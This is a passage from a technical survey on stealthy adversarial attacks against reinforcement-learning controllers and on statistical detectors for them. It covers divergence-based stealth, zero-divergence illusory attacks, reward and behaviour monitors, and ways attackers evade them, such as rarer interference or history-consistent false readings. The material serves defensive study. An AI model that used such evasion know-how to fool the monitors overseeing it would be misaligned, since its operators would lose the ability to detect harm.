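In this model, where the attacker alters commands but not sensor readings, a strictly stealthy attacker can do no harm. The size of the prediction gaps depends directly on how wrong the controller's estimates are, so if the gaps look normal, the estimates are as accurate as usual. Falsifying the readings breaks this connection, because they may then describe a state that the system is not in. An attack on observations can therefore be very harmful even with zero divergence.

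### How soon an alarm can sound

An operator who monitors a running system does not know when an attack might begin. Statisticians call the problem of detecting a change at an unknown time *quickest change detection*. The detector watches a stream of data and should raise an alarm soon after the data's statistics change, without raising too many false alarms beforehand.

Russo and Proutiere based their definition of stealth on this problem. Their attacker replaces the victim's actions, while the victim sees the true states and the actions it meant to take. The evidence of an attack is a sequence of states that would be unlikely after those actions. Let P(·|s, a) be the normal distribution of the next state after action a, and P^φ(·|s, a) the distribution when the attacker φ may replace a. The *information rate* is the average divergence between them:

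I = E[KL(P^φ(·|s, a) ‖ P(·|s, a))]

The average covers the states that the system visits under attack and the actions that the victim chooses there. I measures how much evidence the operator gains per step. If the operator wants an average of at least T steps between false alarms, the expected delay before detection, in the worst case, is at least about

ln(T) / I

This approximation becomes exact as T grows. A method called CUSUM then achieves the minimum delay. It adds up the evidence for an attack from each step, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

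For T = 10,000 and an information rate of I = 0.1, the delay is about 92 steps. Lowering the threshold to tolerate ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay only to 69 steps, because it depends on T only through a logarithm. An attacker who reduces I to 0.01 lengthens the delay to 921 steps. To react within the four steps the lane-keeping car takes to cross the line, a detector would need an information rate of about 2.3 at T = 10,000.

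The version of CUSUM that achieves this minimum requires the attack's statistics. An operator who has to guess them will usually take longer to detect the attack, so the formula is a cautious estimate of how much time the attacker has.

### Stock orders and a linear system

Russo and Proutiere tested their definition on a simulated inventory, where a controller orders stock without knowing future demand. They compared three attackers who changed the orders. The first could change each order only by a limited distance. The second could choose false orders at random, subject to a limit on the information rate. The third used a fixed rule to trade detectability against damage. When the attacks were adjusted to cause a similar loss of reward, the randomised attack was the hardest to detect, taking roughly three times as long as the distance-limited one.

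This comparison limited the information rate to 0.21 nats per step. If the controller ordered stock once a day and the operator accepted one false alarm in 1,000 days, the formula would give a detection delay of about 33 days. The attack is stealthier than the attacks it was compared with, but it would be unlikely to stay hidden for a year from an operator with a good detector.

Randomness helps the attacker because the operator sees only the resulting states. Mixing several false actions can produce a distribution of states closer to normal than any single false action would. The fixed rule in the inventory test could not mix actions, and its information rate took only two values, about 0.56 and zero, depending on how heavily the attacker weighed detectability.

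Also in linear systems, Russo and Proutiere proved that the best attack with normally distributed random changes balances damage and detectability better than the best attack without randomness. They also found a limit on how much weight the attacker can put on damage, which depends on how much random noise the system has. In a two-dimensional example, the limit was about 0.373. As the weight approached this value, the information rate rose and the system came close to instability, where its state would grow without bound and reveal the attack.

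Evaluators can also use the method to find, for a chosen drop in the victim's average reward, the attack with the lowest detectability, measured by an upper bound on the information rate. They can repeat this for several policies and prefer the one for which serious damage is hardest to hide. The calculation requires an accurate model of the system and, as presented, a manageable number of states.

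### Illusory attacks

Russo and Proutiere left attacks on observations for future work. Franzmeyer and colleagues took up this case and called the result *illusory attacks*. Their definition compares the distribution of the victim's whole record, meaning every reading and action in an episode, with and without the attack. A *bounded illusory attack* minimises the victim's expected return while keeping this divergence within η:

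minimise V_r(π∘ν), subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ η

Here ρ is the distribution of records in normal operation and ρ_ν is the distribution under attack. (The original papers write the limit as ε, the same letter as the perturbation bound.) The form of the condition comes from research on *steganography*, hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, which also aims to produce files that no statistical test can distinguish from ordinary ones.

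A *perfect illusory attack* has a divergence of exactly zero but still changes some readings. Suppose the lane-keeping car starts each journey 0.5 metres from the centre of the lane, and is equally likely to start on the left or the right. The attacker reports the opposite side at the start and then keeps every later reading consistent with that false start.

If the car really starts on the right, the first reading is −0.5, so the car steers 0.25 metres further right. The next readings are −0.25, −0.125 and −0.0625, as in any normal journey that starts on the left. The true positions are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, so the car is over the line after three corrections. Journeys appear to start on the left, and on the right, exactly as often as before. No test of the car's readings and actions could detect the attack, however many journeys it covered.

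The perfect attacks in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments also used mirror images of the starting position. They reduced the victim's return from 500 to 30 in CartPole and from 2,595 to 6 in HalfCheetah, but only from 958 to 679 in Hopper. An attacker restricted to perfect imitation can do only as much harm as the system's symmetries allow.

Training the victim to cope with such an attack is also hard. The adversary may base each false reading on everything the victim has seen and done, so the number of possible hidden states keeps growing. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that finding the victim's best policy is intractable in general, even if the victim knows the adversary's rule.

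### A one-step example

In the one-step task mentioned earlier, where the victim's true return falls from 1 to 1/6 under attack, the system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The victim sees a reading of the state and chooses one of two actions, which ends the episode. If the wrong action earns nothing, the returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues give imply that the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B. Without an attack, the victim always chooses correctly, so its expected return is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

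An attacker who doesn't care about detection reports the wrong state every time. The victim always chooses wrongly and earns nothing. But the reading A now appears in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, which gives a divergence of

1/3 × ln(1/2) + 2/3 × ln 2 = 0.231 nats

A perfect illusory attacker always reports B when the true state is A, but reports A in only half of the episodes where the true state is B. The victim then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as in normal operation. It chooses correctly only when the state is B and the attacker reports B, so its expected return is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

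Between these extremes, the best attacker always lies in state A and varies how often to lie in state B:

| Share of B states reported as A | How often the reading is A | Victim's return | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.009 |
| 75% | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| 85% | 0.567 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 100% | 0.667 | 0 | 0.231 |

An attack can do five sixths of the possible harm with no risk of detection. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that in their experiment the divergence stopped rising at about 0.11, where the attack was as effective as an unrestricted one. This doesn't match the calculation, in which an attack with a divergence of 0.11 leaves the victim a return of 0.05, and reducing the return to zero requires a divergence of 0.231. They don't explain the 0.11 figure. It is close to half of 0.231, so they may have averaged over the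 reading and the action, but this is a guess. The returns of 0 and 1/6 don't depend on the 0.11 figure.

Even the unrestricted attack is hard to detect in one episode, because both readings are common in normal operation. A detector with a 3% false-alarm rate would catch it only 6% of the time. Over 50 episodes, normal operation and the perfect attack would each produce about 17 readings of A, while the unrestricted attack would produce about 33, a difference of five standard deviations.

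The example also shows why detection matters to the victim. If the victim knew it faced the perfect attack, it could choose the action for B when the reading was A, and vice versa, for a return of 5/6. Without an attack, however, this policy would always choose wrongly and earn nothing, and the victim cannot tell from the record of readings whether it is under attack. The cautious policy is to ignore the reading and always choose the action for A, which earns 2/3 in either case.

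### Small changes and small divergences

The three definitions of stealth are largely independent. In the mirrored journey, the divergence is zero but every reading is wrong by a metre, so the attack violates any perturbation bound below one metre. An independent position sensor would reveal the error immediately.

The reverse can also happen, because the effect of a small change on the divergence depends on the noise. If a sensor has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, shifting one reading by δ produces a divergence of δ²/(2σ²). A 2-centimetre shift gives 0.02 nats when σ is 10 centimetres, which is almost undetectable, but 200 nats when σ is 1 millimetre, which is easy to detect. Without any noise, even the smallest violation of the dynamics proves tampering.

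An attack can also keep reward normal and still be obvious. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy ignores its battery thermometer, and an attacker makes the thermometer report −400 °C, which is below absolute zero. The robot behaves as before and its return does not change, so the attack is stealthy by the reward definition. But the reading is impossible in normal operation, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

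A small divergence does protect reward if the operator records the reward. Suppose the return in any episode lies between 0 and R. The average of such a quantity can differ between two distributions by at most R times their total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(η/2). Therefore

|change in average recorded return| ≤ R √(η/2)

For R = 1 and η = 0.02, the recorded return can change by at most 0.1. This limit applies to increases as well as decreases, so it also restricts the unexplained rises that the usual definition of reward stealthiness allows.

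The protection is weaker when returns can vary over a wide range. If the warehouse robot normally earns 200 in an episode but could earn anything from 0 to 400, a limit of η = 0.02 allows a change of up to 40 points, or 20% of the normal return. To guarantee a change of at most 10 points, η would have to be 0.00125. The same reasoning applies to any recorded quantity with a fixed range. If the operator records whether each episode contained a collision, an attack with η = 0.02 can raise the share of episodes with collisions by at most ten percentage points.

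A true return outside the record has no such protection, as the one-step example shows. If the operator in that example could also see the true reward, the perfect attack would be easy to detect. A reward of zero never occurs in normal operation, so a single one would prove that something was wrong, and zeros would appear in two thirds of the attacked episodes.

Russo and Proutiere make a similar point about attacks on actions. If the victim observes a reward that depends on the action carried out, the divergence in rewards adds to the information rate. They note that attacks become easy to detect when these rewards are deterministic, because any unexpected value reveals the attack. A divergence therefore means little unless the evaluator states which signals the record includes and whether the attacker can falsify all of them.

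### Comparing actions instead of records

Some measures of stealth use the victim's choices instead of the record. *Policy discrepancy* is the distance between the action probabilities for the true reading, π(·|s), and those for the falsified one, π(·|ν(s)). The *action consistency ratio* is the share of steps at which the victim takes the action it would have taken with the true reading.

A researcher can easily calculate both by running the policy on the true state, which an operator usually doesn't know. To notice an inconsistent action, the operator would need the true reading, and an operator who had it wouldn't need to examine actions. In the mirrored journey, the car steers the wrong way at every step, so the consistency ratio is zero, yet the record is perfectly normal. In the one-step example, the perfect attack has a ratio of only 1/3.

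A high ratio doesn't guarantee stealth either. The impossible battery temperature leaves every action unchanged, so its ratio is 100%. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that an attack is harmless, because a single wrong action can do the damage, as with the racing car.

Limiting policy discrepancy at each step can make a record harder to distinguish from normal, but only if the operator sees the true states and the victim's actions. The actions are then the only evidence of an attack, and small changes in their probabilities are hard to detect. An observation attack also falsifies the readings in the operator's record, and a limit on actions does not ensure that those readings are consistent with one another.

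A recent comparison shows how far these measures can depart from statistical stealth. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, tested six attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that acts on a memory built up from successive camera images. Every attack had to keep its change to each pixel within 24 brightness levels out of 255. One of the six was an illusory attack, based on the work of Franzmeyer and colleagues. The table shows four of the attacks in a task where a simulated figure has to walk:

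| Attack | Return lost | Action divergence | Change between frames | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in actions (MAD) | 1.8% | 0.753 | 9.13 | 0.748 |
| Illusory | 16.5% | 1.018 | 10.97 | 0.445 |
| Fixed pattern (UAP-RL) | 23.3% | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.656 |
| CIVA | 26.1% | 1.130 | 0.65 | 0.710 |

The *action divergence* is the KL divergence between the victim's action probabilities with and without the attack. Wang and colleagues count a high value as a success for the attacker, because it means the victim's behaviour has changed. They judge stealth by how little the perturbation changes from one frame to the next and by how similar each attacked image is to the original. Neither measure tests whether the sequence of images is plausible given the agent's actions.

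By these standards, the illusory attack looks conspicuous and CIVA looks much stealthier, but the results don't show which would be harder to detect from the whole record. A fixed pattern scores zero for change between frames, yet earlier work on universal perturbations found that a suitable detector can recognise such patterns. The results do show that CIVA does more damage within this pixel limit, although each figure averages only five episodes. The illusory attack's original definition allows large changes to an image if the resulting sequence is statistically normal, so a strict pixel limit removes much of its advantage.

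### What the attacker must know

Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the true state and the victim's history, knows how the unattacked system moves from one state to the next, and can collect samples of the victim's behaviour. If the attacker's model of the system is slightly wrong, the false readings will follow the wrong dynamics, and the operator can collect evidence of the difference over time.

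An attacker who alters commands needs less information during the attack than one who falsifies readings. In the linear systems that Bai and colleagues study, the attacker must know the system's equations, its noise levels and the command the controller intended to send. Knowing the true state too would not increase the maximum harm the attacker can do in systems where their bound is attainable. This result does not carry over to falsified readings, which must replace the true state with a convincing alternative.

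A stealthy attack also requires some randomness in the system. Random starting positions, sensor noise and unpredictable surroundings make several sequences of readings plausible, and the attacker can choose among them. If the lane-keeping car always started exactly in the centre and had no noise, only one sequence would be possible, and any false reading would depart from it. Reducing randomness therefore makes attacks easier to detect, apart from any benefit to normal performance.

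This is a problem for the bounded attacks in Franzmeyer and colleagues' four robot tasks. The simulators start each episode at random but then follow fixed physics, so no noise hides small errors. Training limited the squared distance between each false reading and the one the physics predicted from the previous reading and action. That distance would be proportional to the divergence if there were normally distributed noise of a fixed size, but without noise, a small distance does not imply a small divergence.

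The researchers also adjusted the limit for each task to suit their detector's sensitivity. Low detection rates in those tasks are therefore evidence about that detector, and the theoretical limit on all detectors does not apply to them. The perfect attacks, by contrast, follow the simulator's physics exactly and rely only on the random start.

An evaluator checking a claimed value of η faces a similar problem, because the claim concerns the distribution of whole episodes and nobody can observe every possible episode. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a standard result that the error in estimating such distributions shrinks very slowly when the data have many dimensions. For the 17-dimensional readings of one of their simulated robots, halving the error takes about 38 times as much data. An evaluator can calculate the divergence exactly for small models like the one-step example, prove that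 it is zero when a symmetry makes this possible, or, failing that, test the attack against several detectors.

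## Detectors that watch reward

A reward monitor needs much less information than a test of the whole record. An operator who has a score for each episode and some idea of which scores are normal can add a monitor to a finished controller without knowing how its policy works or what kind of attack to expect. The main requirement is that the attacker cannot falsify the score.

### From normal episodes to an alarm

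The operator first runs the controller for a set of *baseline* episodes, believed to be free of attacks, and records the return of each. In operation, the monitor calculates a *running statistic*, such as the average return of the last ten episodes, and raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold. Suppose the warehouse robot's return normally averages 200 with a standard deviation of 10. Ten-episode averages then have a standard deviation of about 3.2, and a threshold of 194.8 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

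A short baseline cannot support a low false-alarm rate. If the operator has five normal episodes and sets the threshold at the lowest of the five returns, a sixth normal episode has a one-in-six chance of falling below it. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 normal episodes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of monitors that predict robot failures, had five calibration runs in its tests outside simulation, too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate.

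The operator also has to record the baseline while no attack is under way, or the monitor will treat returns under attack as normal.

### How many episodes it takes to see a drop

Suppose an attack lowers the average return by Δ, and returns vary from episode to episode with standard deviation σ. The average of n episodes has a standard error of σ/√n. For 5% false alarms, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard errors below the normal average (z_α). To detect 90% of attacks, the average under attack must lie a further 1.282 standard errors below the threshold (z_β). Setting Δ equal to the sum of these distances gives

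n = ((z_α + z_β)σ/Δ)² ≈ 8.6 (σ/Δ)²

In Drone-Run, Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack lowered the return by 6.5, and the normal standard deviation was 2.7. The formula gives 1.5 episodes, so two are enough to detect the attack. In Drone-Circle, where the standard deviation is 54, detecting a drop of 2% (about 14 points) takes about 123 episodes, and detecting a drop half that size would take four times as many.

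The formula assumes that episodes are independent, that returns are roughly normally distributed and that an attack leaves their spread unchanged. The last assumption fails in Drone-Run, where the standard deviation rose to 5.1 under attack. Allowing for this raises the answer from two episodes to three. Episodes are not independent if, say, bad weather lowers a whole day's returns. The published standard deviations pool five separately trained controllers, and a single controller's returns may vary less.

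The formula also assumes that the operator knows the normal average exactly. If the operator estimates it from a baseline with only as many episodes as the test, the required number of episodes doubles.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so an operator who runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test makes this much less likely, but detecting the reward drop then takes four episodes in Drone-Run and about 275 in Drone-Circle.

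### Looking inside the episode

The calculation above reduces each episode to a single number. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can lose a lot of information. Rewards vary far more at some steps of an episode than at others. In Pendulum, a simulated task of balancing a pole, the variance at some steps was up to five orders of magnitude larger than at others. A high reward at one step may also make a high reward likely hundreds of steps later.

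Their test therefore gives each step a weight. The weights are the column sums of Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-step rewards, estimated from the baseline. If the rewards are independent, each weight is one divided by the variance at that step. Greenberg and Mannor proved that this test is the best possible one for detecting a drop of the same size at every step when rewards are normally distributed.

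In an episode of two steps with independent rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, the weights are 1 and 0.01. If both rewards drop by the same amount, the weighted test needs about 25 times fewer episodes than a test of the plain total, because most of the noise in the total comes from the second step.

An attacker who knows the weights can exploit them. If only the second reward drops, the weighted test needs 100 times as many episodes as the plain total. A similar problem arose without an attacker when Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole in Pendulum. Some rewards fell, but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted test failed. They recommend running several tests in parallel, including the plain average and a version that concentrates on the steps with the worst results.

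They also accounted for repeated testing. Their method draws whole episodes at random from the baseline, which preserves the dependence between steps, and strings them together into artificial attack-free runs. It applies every planned test to each run and sets the threshold so that only 5% of these runs raise an alarm.

The experiments used Pendulum, the running robot HalfCheetah and a walking figure called Humanoid, with baselines of 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, though 300 episodes gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah. The monitor ran 10 to 40 tests per episode, each over a short window of 3 or 5 recent episodes and a long window of 30 or 50.

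False alarms stayed close to the target of 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. When the penalty for using force increased, the new tests detected the lower reward in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test of the plain average did not detect the change in Pendulum even when the penalty tripled. In HalfCheetah, the short window was enough to detect a 30% increase in the penalty, but detecting a 10% increase required the long window.

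These were changes to the environment, not attacks, and none was designed to avoid detection. The target false-alarm rate would also be too high for a busy robot. At 5% per 30 episodes, a detector on a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day would raise a false alarm about every three days.

Faster detection usually means more false alarms. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared detectors on teams of agents whose task changed during training. One detector reacted sooner than the others but produced hundreds of false and repeated alarms.

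### Comparing reward with what the agent expected

A monitor can also compare each reward with the agent's own forecast. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, based a defence on the *advantage*, which in its simplest form is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, s is the current reading and s′ is the next one. Suppose the agent expects 50 more points, receives 1 and then expects only 40 more. If we ignore the discount factor γ, the advantage is 1 + 40 − 50 = −9. One negative advantage may be bad luck, but a series of them suggests something has changed.

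This agent keeps learning while under attack, unlike the frozen controllers discussed so far. It has one policy for normal operation and another for attacks, and a "master" agent chooses between the two policies based only on their advantages. The system needs no advance description of the attack.

In a pole-balancing task, the researchers shifted the readings for 5,000 steps, left them unchanged for 10,000 and repeated the cycle. With few exceptions, the master learned to use different policies in the two conditions. The main text plots its choices but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The main figures come from a version where the experimenters told the master when an attack was under way. With long attack periods, that version achieved 99% of the normal return in attack-free tests, compared with 47% for an ordinary agent. These figures show the benefit of perfect detection, but detection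 using the advantage may be imperfect.

Havens and colleagues acknowledge that detection is slightly delayed, because the agent must first receive an unexpected reward. They argue that hiding an attack from this method would be very hard, since every false reading would have to make the agent expect the poor reward it then receives. But some attacks might do this naturally. For example, false readings of heavy traffic ahead would slow a car down and also make its slow progress seem normal.

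The method also assumes that an attack lowers the return and does not alter the reward signal. An attack that pushes a safe policy towards a tempting one produces no shortfall to detect.

### Rises as well as drops

A *two-sided* monitor also raises an alarm when reward is unusually high. Greenberg and Mannor note that their method is easy to adapt for this. However, to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%, the operator has to allow 2.5% on each side, which increases the number of episodes needed to detect a drop by about 23%.

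In return, the monitor can detect many of the attacks that count as stealthy when only drops matter. The rise of almost 60 normal standard deviations in Car-Run, for example, would stand out in a single episode. The next table covers all six of Liu and colleagues' tasks. It shows how far each attack moved the average return, in normal standard deviations, and roughly how many episodes a two-sided monitor would need, allowing for the different spread under attack:

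| Task | Maximum-reward attack: shift | Episodes | Maximum-cost attack: shift | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | +59 | 1 | +59 | 1 |
| Drone-Run | +4.8 | 4 | −2.4 | 4 |
| Ant-Run | +2.9 | 14 | −2.7 | 4 |
| Car-Circle | −15 | 1 | −20 | 1 |
| Drone-Circle | −11 | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Ant-Circle | +1.6 | 6 | −0.03 | 15,000 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, 14 or fewer episodes would be enough. These attacks are therefore much less stealthy than the one-sided definition suggests, provided the operator sees the true reward.

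Checking the return of each episode, instead of waiting for the average to move, could shorten the longest of these 11 delays. In Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised the average return by less than 2% but increased the standard deviation of returns from 3.8 to 26.4. If returns are normally distributed, about 80% of attacked episodes would fall outside the range that contains 95% of unattacked ones.

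The exception is the maximum-cost attack in Ant-Circle, which raised the average cost from 4.5 to 67 and lowered the return by less than one point. No practical reward monitor could detect a change that small. Liu and colleagues did not design this attack to keep reward constant, so an attacker who tried to do so might get similar results in other tasks.

An attacker can also interfere less often. If the maximum-cost attack in Drone-Run affected only one episode in ten, the average drop in reward would shrink to 0.65 points, and a one-sided test of the average would need about 150 episodes to detect it instead of two. By then, about 15 of those episodes would have been unsafe.

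A recent comparison on HalfCheetah suggests that many disturbances have little effect on reward. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) applied eight kinds of disturbance to each of 21 trained agents, for 168 trials. A two-sided reward monitor, with thresholds three standard deviations from normal, detected the disturbance in 44% of trials. Their own monitor, which tracks four statistics of readings and actions, detected it in 89%. The median detection delay was 184 measurement windows for the reward monitor and 42 for theirs. The reward monitor often missed moderate sensor noise because the policy partly compensated for it.

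The comparison favours the four-statistic monitor because it has four chances to raise an alarm in every window. If the values were independent and normally distributed, one statistic would cross its threshold by chance in about 39% of undisturbed runs of 184 windows, and at least one of four would in about 86%. Real windows are not fully independent, so the true rates may be lower, but detection rates are still comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. None of the disturbances was a deliberate attack.

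### Late scores and false scores

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, or only for success. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that such rewards make it harder to detect an attacker before serious damage becomes inevitable. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and nothing otherwise, and an attack lowers its success rate from 98% to 93%. A one-sided monitor would need about 124 deliveries to detect the difference with 90% power. By then, the attack would have caused about six extra failures.

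A score calculated from falsified readings may never reveal the attack. In the lane-keeping example, the car's calculated return barely fell. Adjusting the weights or thresholds can't recover information that the score doesn't contain.

Even an accurate monitor that detects an attack in the first episode can be too late if the harm happens within that episode. In Car-Run, a monitor that checks the return at the end of the episode would detect the attack the first time, but only after the car had broken its safety limits in about 184 of 200 steps. Greenberg and Mannor tested HalfCheetah during the episode, every 25 steps. Testing that often would leave time to stop a long attack like the one on Car-Run, but would not help the lane-keeping car, which crosses the line after four steps.

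### Measuring the harm itself

If reward is a poor guide to safety, a detector can monitor cost instead. The Ant-Circle attack that was almost undetectable from reward raised the average cost by almost nine times its normal standard deviation. A monitor with access to the true cost would therefore usually detect it in one episode, while a reward monitor would need 15,000.

The cost has to come from a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. If an attacker makes a car speed by lowering its speedometer reading, a monitor that uses the same speedometer records no violation, but a roadside radar would detect the speeding immediately. In a Car-Run episode with 184 violations, an independent sensor that checked every step would register the first violation by step 17, early enough to prevent most of the others.

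Speed can be measured continuously, but collisions are rare and so provide little evidence. Suppose a robot normally has one collision in 10,000 episodes and an attack raises this to one in 1,000. Even with the attack in every episode, the operator would wait an average of 1,000 episodes for the first collision. An alarm triggered by the first collision would need about 2,300 episodes to detect 90% of attacks, and a normal robot has about a 21% chance of causing a false alarm in that time. Waiting for the third collision within about 5,300 episodes would still detect 90% of attacks and lower the false-alarm rate to 1.7%, but the robot would have three collisions before the operator was alerted.

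Small increases in the violation rate are hard to rule out even when violations are common. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates that if an event normally occurs in 45% of trials, ruling out a one-percentage-point increase at strict error rates takes about 22,900 trials on average. He also tested a monitor that continuously checked systems run by language models and withdrew their permission to operate when the evidence became strong enough. The adversary could see the monitor's calculations. Violations fell from 12 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, but the systems also carried out fewer tasks.

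Some harm only becomes visible later, such as wear in a robot's joints or contamination in a batch of medicine. If a delivery robot makes 200 deliveries a day and an operator inspects it once a week, an attack could affect up to 1,400 deliveries before the next inspection. When a single violation causes irreversible harm, such as hitting a person, an alarm triggered by that violation can only prevent later violations.

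Measuring how close the machine comes to a violation gives earlier warning. Suppose an independent sensor records the robot's smallest distance from any person in each episode. This distance normally averages 1.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If an attack reduces the average to 1.2 metres, four episodes are enough to detect the change, possibly before any collision. This works only if the machine approaches the hazard gradually and the attack doesn't cause a collision in the first few episodes.

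## Detectors that watch readings and behaviour

An attack that leaves the reward unchanged may still disturb the readings a controller receives or the actions it takes. To detect such changes, designers record the controller's readings and actions when it is not under attack, and the detector measures how far each new reading or action departs from that record. This method needs neither a reward score nor a second sensor.

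Most of the detectors described here date from 2017 to 2023, and their designers tested them on attacks from those years. Hafez and colleagues' four-statistic monitor dates from 2026, but they did not test it on deliberate attacks.

### Comparing each image with a forecast

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector for agents that play video games. A neural network predicts the current frame from the last few frames and the agent's last few actions. The policy then computes action probabilities for both the predicted frame and the frame the agent received. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

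Suppose that, given the predicted frame, the policy would move up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. Given the frame that actually arrived, it would move up with probability 0.2 and down with probability 0.8. The absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to 1.4, out of a possible 2. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame so it can keep playing.

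The researchers trained the predictor on a million frames from each of five Atari games. They attacked half the frames in each episode, changing pixels by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. They reported *recall*, the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *precision*, the share of alarms that are real attacks. The detector generally did better than three others, which were designed for single images and cannot check whether a frame follows from the one before.

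Precision depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered frames and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. Its precision is 95% if half the frames are altered, but 15% if only one in a hundred is. The published curves therefore don't show how often the detector would disturb an agent in ordinary use.

Tekgul and colleagues later built their own version of this detector and tested it in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Against a standard attack that calculates a new change for each frame, the agent kept its full score of 21. Against four attacks that reuse a pattern over many frames, its average scores ranged from −21 to 0.7, at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.01. Lin and colleagues expected changes aimed at the policy to have little effect on the predictor. But the predictor works from earlier frames, so a pattern present in all of them may carry over into its forecast, which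 could explain the difference. Tekgul and colleagues point to the predictor's accuracy and the choice of threshold.

Lin and colleagues also found that detection depended heavily on accurate forecasts, so the method suits video games and indoor robots better than a busy street, where the next image is hard to predict. They assumed the attacker did not know about the detector and left informed attackers as an open problem. They thought an informed attacker would have to start earlier and alter more frames to mislead the predictor as well, which would make the attack easier to spot. But the history-aligned attacks that Sun, Liu and colleagues described in 2025 produce false images that follow from what the controller has recently observed, which is the property this detector checks.

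### Patterns in the actions

Tekgul and colleagues' own detector, AD³, ignores the images and uses only the agent's actions. In normal play, each action follows another at a fairly stable rate. AD³ learns these rates from 12 attack-free episodes and uses 24 more to set a threshold. It then estimates the same rates for the current episode and calculates the KL divergence between the two sets at every step. It raises an alarm when the divergence is above the threshold for most of a time window.

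The tests covered three games, three types of agent and five attacks. In Pong, AD³ had perfect precision and recall in all 15 combinations of agent and attack. In Freeway, it had perfect scores in 12 of the 15 combinations. In the other three combinations, it missed between 20% and 50% of attacked episodes because the attacks changed too few of the agent's actions. Results were more mixed in Breakout, where for one agent precision was 0.7 against four attacks, and precision and recall were both 0.2 against the fifth. So AD³ did not catch every attack, despite the earlier claim.

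Even the perfect scores are uncertain. The researchers chose the detector settings that gave the best results for each game and agent, apparently using the same attacks they then reported. The results also come from only ten episodes, and a detector that catches ten attacks out of ten could still have a true recall as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

AD³ is also slow. In Pong, it ignores the first 400 steps while its estimates settle and then uses windows of 200 steps, so an alarm takes well over 500 steps. In Breakout, the researchers shortened the wait to 60 steps because attacked episodes could end after as few as 112. Stopping the game at the alarm prevented every loss in ten games of Pong, but only because a suspended game did not count as a loss.

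Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about AD³ could interfere less often, but they argue that this would make the attack less effective. That argument is weak for these games, because the critical point attack that Sun, Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 needed only two altered steps in Pong and Breakout. Two unusual actions would barely change the rates that AD³ measures. AD³ would also not detect the mirrored journey of the lane-keeping car, because the car's sequence of actions is exactly the same as on a normal journey.

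Detectors of abnormal actions can also serve as a yardstick for attackers. Besides the ℓ∞ distance, the 2025 study *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* reports the F1 score of such a detector, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A low F1 score is good for the attacker, but F1 depends on precision, and so on how often the attacker interferes. The hypothetical detector above, with 90% recall and 5% false alarms, has an F1 of 0.92 if half the readings are false and 0.26 if 1% are. An attack could therefore look stealthier just because it is rarer. F1 scores are comparable only between tests with the same detector and the same share of attacked steps.

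### Reconstructing and repairing readings

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) combines detection with repair. Its detector is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a sequence of readings and then reconstructs it. Because the network is trained only on normal sequences, it should reconstruct normal readings well and falsified ones badly. The detector flags a reading if any component differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold.

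A second network then estimates the true reading, and the unchanged policy acts on this estimate. The researchers trained this network by applying attacks to stored recordings, so no robot had to fall over. They trained it on two kinds of attack, but it also repaired readings from two other kinds about as accurately.

The tests covered ten controllers, two in each of five simulated robot tasks. At worst, the detector correctly classified 95% of normal readings. Under attack, its F1 score was above 0.94 and it missed fewer than 4% of false readings in all but two cases. Extra false alarms lowered the F1 score to 0.82 and 0.88 in those two.

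Each alarm only replaces one reading with an estimate, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per reading is tolerable. The defended controllers kept between 91% and 100% of their normal reward when nobody attacked them. The same rate would be too high if every alarm stopped the robot, because a 300-step episode would have about 15 false alarms.

The repair helped in every test, but by very different amounts. For one Humanoid controller, it raised the reward under attack from 585 to 5,130, close to normal. For one Ant controller, it raised the reward from −157 to only 1,042, compared with 5,538 without an attack. So even if a detector recognises almost every false reading, most of the lost reward may not be recovered if the repaired readings are not good enough.

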